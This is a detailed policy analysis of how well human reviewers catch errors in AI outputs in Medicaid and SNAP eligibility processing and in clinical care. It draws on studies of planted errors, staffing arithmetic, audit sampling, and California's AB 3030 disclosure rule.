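### Matching the review to the output

Before choosing a form of review, an agency should ask whether to use the tool for the decision at all. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. The agency can rely mostly on a trustworthy algorithm when the decision needs little discretion. In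 mixed cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

If the tool passes, four questions settle most of the rest:

1. **How bad could a wrong output be?** If the worst result is a clumsy sentence in a letter, a sample and some totals will do.
2. **Can anyone undo it before it does harm?** If not, a person has to decide before the output takes effect.
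3. **Would the affected person notice?** If not, complaints and appeals will say nothing about the error, and the agency has to go looking for it with random samples.
4. **Does the reviewer have evidence that did not come from the tool?** If not, the reviewer's approval adds almost nothing. The agency must supply the evidence or stop using the tool for that output.

| Output | Worst result | Undone in time? | Noticed? | Independent evidence | Review |
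|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal deadline given by a voice agent | Lost coverage | Only before the real deadline | Probably not | The case record | Test the source of the dates first, then sample calls |
| Automatic renewal on matched wages | Public money spent on an ineligible person | Mostly, at the next renewal | No | Pay stubs, employer | Tool approves, people audit a sample |
| Claims search that finds no exemption | Lost coverage | Often not | No | The member and her doctor | Every case goes to a worker |
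| Proposed denial of coverage | Interrupted treatment | Often not | Yes, if the letter arrives | The full file, a phone call | A worker decides first |
| Proposed cut in home-care hours | Injury at home | No | Yes | The case manager's notes | A qualified reviewer decides first |

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Agencies are most likely to have trouble with the question about evidence. A worker who sees only the software's summary of a pay stub can check whether the summary is internally consistent, but not whether it states the right wage.

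In the article summarised by Stanford Health Policy, Mello and Nagireddy recommend that states phase in AI by task, starting with tasks it tends to do well, such as checking a county's unemployment rate or whether someone is enrolled in Medicare Part B. Language models can also extract facts from a scanned pay stub or a clinician's handwritten notes, as long as they flag uncertain cases for a person. Mello and Nagireddy consider tasks that need more subjective judgment riskier, and their leading example is assessing medical frailty.

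Mello and Nagireddy also worry about who will supply the software. Thirty states plan to keep their existing vendors, and 16 of those use a company whose earlier eligibility algorithms made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. A state in that position has good reason to start with the narrowest tasks. They also suggest that states require monthly dashboards showing error rates, appeals and procedural disenrollments (people removed over paperwork).

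### Authority, time, information and training

*Rethinking the Loop* is a joint report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban drew on a workshop with officials, advocates, technical experts and people who receive benefits. Reviewers need four things for their oversight to work.

Authority means that the reviewer can change the result. The agency should write down whether a worker may overrule the software entirely or only adjust its figure within a margin. It should also check whether its incentives discourage workers from using that authority. UnitedHealth's alleged goal of staying within 1% of a projection would have left coordinators with formal authority but no real power to change the result. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026)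 goes further, recommending that operators be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to add reviewers and reviewing hours as software produces more decisions, and to subtract that cost from the savings they expect. Agencies that bought the software because they couldn't hire will not welcome this advice. The EDPS also recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during oversight work.

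Reviewers need to see the original documents as well as the software's reading of them, and to know the software's known bugs and its error rates for different groups. When they see the software's recommendation also matters. In an experiment cited in *Rethinking the Loop*, a wrong recommendation swayed people less if they had already made their own judgment.

Training should include real cases in which the tool was wrong. According to the report, nobody yet knows what good training for this job looks like, so an agency has to test whether its own training changes what reviewers catch.

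### Staffing 10,000 renewals a month

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 renewals a month. Its system approves 6,000 on matched data and sends 4,000 to staff, who spend 20 minutes on each, or about 1,333 hours in total. If a full-time worker has 140 hours a month for cases after leave, meetings and training, the agency needs about 9.5 full-time workers.

The software proposes denying 1,000 of the 4,000 cases, and 10% of those denials are wrong. Without review, 100 eligible people would lose coverage each month.

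| Wrong denials that reviewers catch | People who wrongly lose coverage each month | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 360 |
| 30% | 70 | 840 |

Both rows cost the same because the agency employs 9.5 people in either case, and in both it can truthfully say that a human reviews every denial. But the staff in one row catch wrong denials for 480 more people a year than the staff in the other. An agency can't tell which row describes it unless it has measured how many wrong denials its staff catch.

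It could add a second reviewer for each proposed denial, which the EDPS recommends for decisions with a serious effect on someone's rights. At 20 minutes each, that takes another 333 hours, or 2.4 workers. If the second reviewer also catches 70% of the remaining errors, wrongful losses fall from 30 to 9. If each reviewer catches only 30%, losses fall from 70 to 49, which is still more than the 30 left by a single reviewer who catches 70%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two reviewers miss cases independently, and two people who read the same misleading summary will probably miss the same ones.

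Improving the software may be the better investment. If the vendor cut the share of wrong proposals from 10% to 5%, even the weak reviewers would leave only 35 wrongful losses.

### What a sample of 300 can show

Nobody has looked at the 6,000 automatic approvals. Suppose the agency draws 300 of them at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors.

If 1% of all the approvals were wrong, each sampled case would have a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 300 were right would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 4.9%. An error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time, so the agency can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases in an error-free sample.

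At 20 minutes a case, the audit takes 100 hours a month, or about 0.7 of a worker. That is cheap, but the result is easy to overstate:

- One percent of 6,000 is still 60 wrong approvals a month.
- A single error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.
- If the auditors themselves miss half of the errors, the limit is about 2%.
- If only 15 of the 300 people are self-employed, a clean result for those 15 shows only that their error rate is below about 18%.

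The agency should therefore draw separate samples for groups whose cases are hard to match. It should also sample denials and cases the system closed because no form came back, since the clean result covers only approvals. The EDPS checklist calls for samples with both positive and negative outcomes, and gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. But precision depends far more on the number of cases than on the percentage. In a small program with 200 decisions, a 10% sample is 20 cases, which is too few to prove much.

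### Directing reviewers to likely errors

Random samples measure the error rate but are an inefficient way to find errors to correct. Chohlas-Wood (2026) used a simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* to compare ways of choosing which food-assistance cases to check before benefits go out. From October 2027, a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more, counting both overpayments and underpayments, must pay at least 5% of the cost of those benefits.

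The data came from the federal government's quality control reviews, in which auditors investigate a random sample of households in depth. Chohlas-Wood trained a statistical model on cases from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, then used it to rank the 2024 cases by risk of error. Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI flags by taking the errors auditors had recorded, assuming which of them a language model could spot in the case file, and adding some false alarms.

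| | Review by risk score | Review by AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer gets | A case that is likely to contain an error somewhere | A specific discrepancy to check |
| Assumed time | 10 minutes for each part of the case | 5 minutes for each flag |
| Assumed success | 50% chance of correcting the errors in that part | 80% chance of correcting a flagged error |
| Main weakness | Time spent on cases without errors | No trace in the file of, say, a job the household never reported |

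Chohlas-Wood also assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that 80% of its flags would be actual errors. In a combined approach, reviewers checked the flagged cases first and then searched the unflagged ones, starting with the riskiest cases in each group.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold. The combined approach brought 26 of them below it, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. In the median jurisdiction where both the combined approach and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as the combined approach. In Massachusetts, flags alone missed too many errors for the state to reach the target. In California, flags alone reached the target quickly, while risk scores alone needed about ten times as much staff time.

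Much of the sevenfold difference follows from the assumptions. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags and correct about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8), or carry out ordinary checks on six parts of cases. If one part in five contained an error, a figure invented for this example, the ordinary checks would correct 0.6 errors. The combined approach stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, but no real AI system has been shown to flag these errors so reliably. The cost estimates also exclude building the system.

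The times are at least in a realistic range. In one state, experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check a case for income errors alone and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check.

A Medicaid agency can borrow the idea of pointing reviewers to a specific discrepancy, but it has to choose which errors to look for. The simulation covered households already receiving food benefits, so it provides no evidence about people whom a state wrongly turned away. If a Medicaid agency flagged the errors that bring penalties, its reviewers would spend their time finding ineligible people. In the invented agency, flagging signs of error in the 1,000 proposed denials, such as wages that have dropped since the last match or a doctor's letter that nobody opened, would protect more people from losing coverage.

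### When the queue outgrows the staff

Suppose the invented agency's members all used to renew once a year and now have to renew every six months. Its monthly renewals rise from 10,000 to 20,000, and 8,000 of those now go to staff, so the agency needs 19 workers but has 9.5.

If the workers keep spending 20 minutes on each case, 4,000 cases are left over after the first month. A case that arrives then waits another month, as long as the 30 days a member has to answer a notice of noncompliance. After three months, 12,000 cases are waiting. The workers could instead clear every case by spending 10 minutes on each. That looks much better in a monthly report, but they would probably catch fewer errors in half the time. If the software still proposes denials at the same rate, it now proposes 2,000 a month, 200 of them wrong. If the catch rate fell from 70% to 30%, wrongful losses would rise from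 30 a month to 140, even though the agency had not changed its software or its policy on human review.

Delays also create more work. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines Missouri's food-assistance call centers, which applicants had to phone for a required interview. Some called ten or twenty times without getting through, and callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, and in *Holmes v. Knodell* a federal judge found that the state had violated due process.

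The formula that federal guidance mentions for staffing call centers assumes that people who hang up won't call back. Applicants for food benefits do call back, because they have nowhere else to go, so long waits lead to repeat calls and the formula recommends too few staff. Daw and colleagues also show that an agency can reach the same waiting time with fewer new hires if it shortens calls or lengthens the period between renewals. The 2025 law rules out longer renewal periods for Medicaid's expansion group, so the remaining options for that group are hiring, better software and fewer unnecessary requests for documents.

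An agency should decide in advance what happens to members when it falls behind on reviews. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming a positive determination when they can't provide oversight in time. At renewal, coverage would continue until a worker reviewed the case. Some ineligible people would stay enrolled longer, and the 3% limit will make states reluctant. But the agency should bear that cost because it caused the delay. Before writing such a rule, a state needs legal advice on how it fits with the removals that federal law requires.

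### The case against requiring human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that requiring oversight can make things worse. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. According to Green, the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

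Green argues that the greater danger of requiring human review is that officials approve flawed tools they would otherwise have rejected, because a person will check the results. When a tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better reviewers would not fully solve this problem, because good oversight also makes it harder to argue that an agency should reject an unjust tool altogether.

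Green would put the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

Later work on oversight concedes much of this. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when reviewers get responsibility without the means to prevent harm, but argue that oversight can work if an organisation assigns it deliberately, trains people for it, spreads it over several layers and judges it by whether harm falls. The EDPS agrees that oversight can't make up for a bad system, and says that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its owner has fixed it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite Green repeatedly but still want a person involved in individual decisions.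 They also want oversight to cover the choice of whether to use AI at all, and want people who receive benefits to have a say in it.

Another reply is that even poor review helps once a tool is running. In the invented agency, reviewers who catch only 30% of the wrong denials save 30 people a month from losing coverage. Green does not want to remove the reviewers. The disagreement is over whether to compare the reviewed tool with the same tool unreviewed or with workers deciding without it. Suppose the agency's workers would wrongly deny 50 people a month if they decided every case without software. The new system improves on that if good reviewers cut wrongful denials to 30, but with weak reviewers it wrongly denies 70. The agency has then made things worse while promising the public that a human checks every denial.

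Green is right that a legal requirement for human review doesn't distinguish between these two agencies. Much of Green's evidence concerns older tools that produced risk scores for judges and police, and checking a wage against a pay stub is easier than judging a prediction. That is a reason to expect better results from eligibility workers, but an agency still has to measure them. It can run the software on old cases with known correct outcomes, have its own staff review the proposals, and compare the results with what the staff decide without the software. If the staff do no better with the software, a promise to review its output doesn't justify buying it.

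### Signs that review has become a formality

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never override the tool | The tool is nearly always right | Add test cases with known errors |
| Reviewers spend seconds on a case | The cases are simple | Time a careful worker on the same files |
| Nobody ever reverses a denial | The denials are correct | Reinvestigate a random sample, including people who never appealed |
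| Overrides suddenly drop | The vendor fixed a fault | Ask what changed in the software, the workload or the staff's targets |
| Written reasons repeat the tool's wording | The tool explained the case well | Ask the reviewer what evidence in the file supports the decision |

The hypothetical agency can estimate what override rate to expect. If 10% of proposed denials are wrong, reviewers who catch 70% of the errors will override about 7% of the proposals, and reviewers who catch 30% will override about 3%. An override rate of 0.2% would mean that the software is far more accurate than the agency thought or that hardly anyone is checking.

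Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions. Green points out that people often override algorithms in ways that make the outcome worse, so the agency needs to know how many overrides were right.

Test cases are the most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The EDPS recommends regularly introducing simulated errors, as long as they don't affect real people, and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. If an agency plants 20 wrong denials for fictional members and its reviewers catch 14, its best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. The agency would need to repeat the test for several months before relying on the figure.

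Time per case is easier to measure, because the system already logs when a worker opens and closes a file. A worker who handles 60 denials in an hour has one minute for each, which isn't enough to open a doctor's letter and compare it with the claims search. If workers are moving that fast, the agency should stop sending out denials until it has enough staff to read the files, and then have someone reopen a sample of those already sent.

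## How well clinicians check AI output

The staffing example used two invented rates, with reviewers catching either 70% or 30% of the software's wrong denials. When researchers measured how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients, the doctors caught about 33% of the errors.

Clinicians who work with navigation tools mostly oversee four kinds of output.

| Output | What the clinician checks | What is easy to miss |
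|---|---|---|
| Drafted reply to a patient's message | Whether the advice is right and urgent enough | A warning sign that the draft ignores |
| Summary of an intake conversation | Whether it matches what the patient said | A question the tool never asked |
| Symptom alert | Whether the patient needs help, and how soon | A sick patient who triggered no alert |
| Follow-up call by a voice agent | The recording or a summary, after the call | Advice the patient has already acted on |

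### Drafted replies with planted errors

Many clinics let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit any draft before sending it. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

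Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors caught that error.

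At least 13 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, but only seven to nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited it and left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as evidence of careful review would have concluded that those doctors had reviewed the draft carefully.

Most of the doctors liked the drafts, and 90% considered them trustworthy, which is understandable because 14 of the 18 had nothing seriously wrong with them. Biro and colleagues point out that complacency tends to increase as a tool becomes more reliable. A better model would make fewer errors, but its reviewers might catch a smaller share of them.

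The simulation was small, and it had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without a draft. Some of the doctors who missed the ketoacidosis might also have missed it without a draft. The result shows that their review was a weak safeguard, but not that the drafts made them perform worse.

In real clinics, staff reject most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* examined audit logs for 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply, which gave staff more to review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of drafted replies and found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It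 can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations, in which drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions or included irrelevant medical details.

Clinicians' low use of AI drafts doesn't show that they catch the dangerous errors, because it is easier to reject a clumsy draft than to notice that a well-written one misses a blood clot. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a month and 2% of the drafts contain a serious error. If its doctors catch a third of these errors, about 13 of the 20 faulty replies reach patients.

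### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

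Doctors who got only sound ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some faulty ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of that difference came from the three cases with errors, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

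This trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without any advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that in a study of 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide accurately, but incorrect advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it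 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A clinic would be right to have its most experienced staff check AI output, but even the very experienced readers in this experiment were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### A system that takes the history and a doctor who releases the advice

An alternative to checking single replies is to have a doctor review a whole intake conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and leaves all individual advice to a doctor. By individual advice they mean a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test, a medicine or a referral, that is specific to the patient. The process has five steps:

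1. The system asks about the patient's symptoms, medical history and medicines. A second AI component checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if necessary, up to three times.
2. The system forms a provisional list of diagnoses, which it doesn't share with the patient, and asks questions to narrow it down.
3. It summarises what it has learned, lets the patient correct the summary, and explains that a doctor will see the conversation.
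4. It writes a structured note with the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan, along with a draft message to the patient.
5. A doctor reads the note beside the full transcript and edits it. The doctor then releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor doesn't have to be online during the interview. Other services supervise more closely. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat service from the company Alan, in which a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes. That catches errors sooner, but it limits the number of conversations to what the doctors on duty can follow.

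In the test, trained actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They had the same interviews with g-AMIE, early-career doctors, and nurse practitioners or physician assistants, all under the same rule against giving advice. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes without knowing their source.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
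|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message released, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The reviewing doctors did little to improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. Independent doctors who compared the notes before and after editing considered the diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 cases and worse in 13. They also thought the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The release rate of 93.3% therefore reflects the reviewers' willingness to sign and does not establish that the messages were right.

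The reviewers may not be at fault. When most diagnoses are already correct, edits have more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. The reviewers also had no special training for the task, and the independent doctors may have disagreed with them about what good care is. The review had benefits that the diagnosis scores don't measure. Reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added missing tests or a more urgent next step. In one case, g-AMIE's note had not mentioned that the patient might need hospital care.

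Review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, so if a consultation takes 20 minutes, the review takes 12. A clinic that allows two minutes per case would not be doing the kind of review that Vedadi and colleagues tested. Their reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

The results come from actors typing at a screen, and Google's parent company paid for the study and employed the researchers. The early-career doctors and nurses were also doing an unfamiliar job, since they don't normally withhold advice until a colleague approves it. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old. A newer one would probably take a better history, but there is no reason to assume doctors would edit its notes better.

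The biggest limitation for navigation is delay. A patient who needs an ambulance can't wait for a doctor to open the file, so urgent cases still need a live transfer to a nurse. Because g-AMIE takes a medical history, a health plan's renewal line that used it would no longer count as navigation.

### Penda Health: AI that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the roles by having software check its clinicians' work. Its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training followed by an internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult. The officer makes every decision, but whenever they finish a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a color. Green means no concerns,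 yellow offers advice that the officer may open or ignore, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda had to experiment with when the tool should check the notes. An earlier version ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda also considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

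Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of these officers' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients. This difference could be due to chance.

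In a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool in 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The officers with AI again wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

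Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, though the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. The trial therefore shows neither that the tool is useless nor that it made patients healthier.

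An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in about 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases. So these officers mostly made the opposite mistake from the doctors in Pakistan, by rejecting some good advice in whole or in part.

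If a doctor overlooks an error in an AI-drafted message, the error reaches the patient, whereas a Penda officer who ignores a correct alert gives the care they had already planned. A wrong alert can still lead an officer to abandon a good plan, but the officer has examined the patient and so has some basis for rejecting the alert.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought it was a cold until a yellow alert flagged the boy's fast heart rate. Njeri then listened to the boy's heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time.

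The one measurement related to the officers' skill is the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red. Korom and colleagues found that it fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The officers may have learned to avoid mistakes, or they may have learned which notes avoid a red response. To find out whether they were gaining or losing skill, Penda would have to test them with the tool switched off.

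### Nurses and chemotherapy alerts

*Evaluation of an AI-assisted digital health follow-up system integrating humanistic care* (Jing, Ye and Liu, 2026) describes a service for chemotherapy patients at a hospital in Qingdao, China. Patients report their symptoms on a phone, and fixed rules determine which reports trigger an alert. A DeepSeek model writes plain-language explanations and drafts supportive replies. Trained nurses review the alerts, decide what each patient needs, and can change or withhold anything the model has written.

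Over three months, 96 patients sent 876 symptom reports and the system raised 214 alerts. Nurses judged that 187 of these (87.4%) needed further assessment or follow-up. They took action on 168, mostly with a phone call or extra guidance, and referred seven patients to a physician.

It makes sense to leave alerts to fixed rules, because a hospital can read a rule, test it and explain why it did or didn't produce an alert. But the 87.4% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The nurses judged alerts against predefined symptom criteria, and the system had also used predefined symptom criteria to raise them, so agreement was likely. At least 662 reports produced no alert, and Jing and colleagues don't report how many serious symptoms those reports contained or how often nurses changed the model's drafts.

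Patients in the program reported a better quality of life than 93 patients who had ordinary follow-up. But patients' preferences helped determine who joined, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some figures also conflict. All 189 patients reportedly completed the final assessment, yet the completion rate for the AI group is 92 out of 96. The service reports a nurse response within 24 hours for 94 of 96 "inquiries or alerts", although it logged 372 inquiries and 214 alerts.

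Nurses checked the alerts during scheduled working hours. A fever during chemotherapy can be an emergency, so a hospital that copies this arrangement needs someone to receive alerts at night. A 24-hour response target would be far too slow for a patient with such a fever.

### What helps reviewers

Reviewers seem harder to mislead when they form their own view before seeing the AI's, as in the experiment that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite. Penda's officers also reach their own conclusion before the AI comments. A clinic could similarly hide a drafted reply until the doctor has read the patient's message and chosen a level of urgency. In the ketoacidosis case, the doctor would have had to think about the child before reading about stomach viruses. The clinic should test this with planted errors first, because the red alerts at Penda suggest that people who have made up their minds may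 also reject good advice.

Reviewers need the source data too. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The doctors reviewing g-AMIE's notes could check them against the transcript, which probably helped them find the invented details. But a transcript won't include answers to questions nobody asked, and the doctors wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient. Having the source data also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch mistakes. The doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues had every patient's message and still missed most of the errors.

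Likewise, more time helps only if the reviewer spends it on evidence that could show the tool is wrong. The doctors in Pakistan had 12.5 minutes per case, slightly more than the median visit at Penda, and bad advice still misled them.

Showing reviewers what is uncertain has the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 AI-trained doctors and gave them six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

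Because the doctors got both cues together, the trial can't show which one worked. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the warnings were useful far more often than they would be in a clinic. A green light could also make things worse when all the models share a mistake. Still, pointing doctors to the doubtful cases takes little effort, and a clinic can test it on its own drafts.

Longer explanations are a less reliable remedy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment, radiologists diagnosed cases using AI explanations in different formats. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most across 2,020 assessments by 101 radiologists. A list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. Clinics therefore can't assume that an explanation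 will make their reviewers more critical.

### What California's AB 3030 assumes about review

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. An email must carry the disclaimer at the beginning, and a voice agent must speak it at the start and end of the call. A message needs neither the disclaimer nor the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it.

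| What a California clinic sends | Notice required? |
|---|---|
| AI-written explanation of a test result, sent automatically | Yes |
| The same explanation, after a doctor has read and reviewed it | No |
| The same explanation, after a navigator with no license or certificate has read it | Yes |
| AI-written appointment reminder | No, because scheduling is administrative |
| AI voice call about a patient's symptoms | Yes, because nobody can review the words before the patient hears them |

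There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A doctor who approves a draft adopts it, much as doctors have long done with standard letters written by others. Patients who see the same disclaimer on every message may stop reading it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have a qualified person read what they send, which some might not do otherwise.

But AB 3030 sets no minimum for how carefully the provider must review the message. The doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues could have qualified for the exemption by reading each draft, including the ones whose errors they missed. A message that is still wrong then goes out without the notice, so the patient has less reason to question it. The exemption does not determine whether the doctor also faces a malpractice claim.

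The evidence doesn't justify that much trust in a review. Dropping the disclaimer is defensible, since a patient may have little use for knowing that AI wrote the first draft, but the contact instructions are much harder to justify dropping because they help the patient when the doctor has missed something. Clinics should keep the instructions on every message, which AB 3030 allows.

Suppose the woman who is short of breath lives in California and writes to her clinic that one calf has become swollen and sore. The AI drafts a friendly reply about resting the leg, and her doctor, with 40 messages left to answer, sends it. Swelling in one leg together with breathlessness can mean a blood clot has reached the lungs. Under AB 3030, the reply doesn't have to mention AI or give her a number to call. A standard line telling patients to call 911 if they have trouble breathing, with the nurse's number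 for other worries, might get her to hospital even though the AI and the doctor both missed the clot.

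## How well caseworkers and eligibility workers check AI output

Caseworkers often consult a chatbot because they don't know the rule, so they have little to check its answer against, whereas doctors can compare an AI draft with what they learned in medical school. In a randomized experiment in Los Angeles, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion from a chatbot answered correctly about half as often as those who saw none.

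Those caseworkers worked for nonprofits and helped people apply for benefits, much as navigators do. Less research exists on eligibility workers, who decide the cases, and no published trial seems to have measured how often they catch wrong denials that software proposes. The closest evidence comes from other jobs and programs.

### The Los Angeles experiment

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers for *LLMs in social services* between May and July 2025. They averaged about four years of experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

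Gosciak and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose. They started from mistakes that government agencies had made in real SNAP cases, used GPT-4 to write scenarios around them, and had at least two experts verify each answer. One question is whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A client over 60 who receives Social Security may, but a younger client without a disability may not. Someone guessing at random would answer 20% to 25% correctly.

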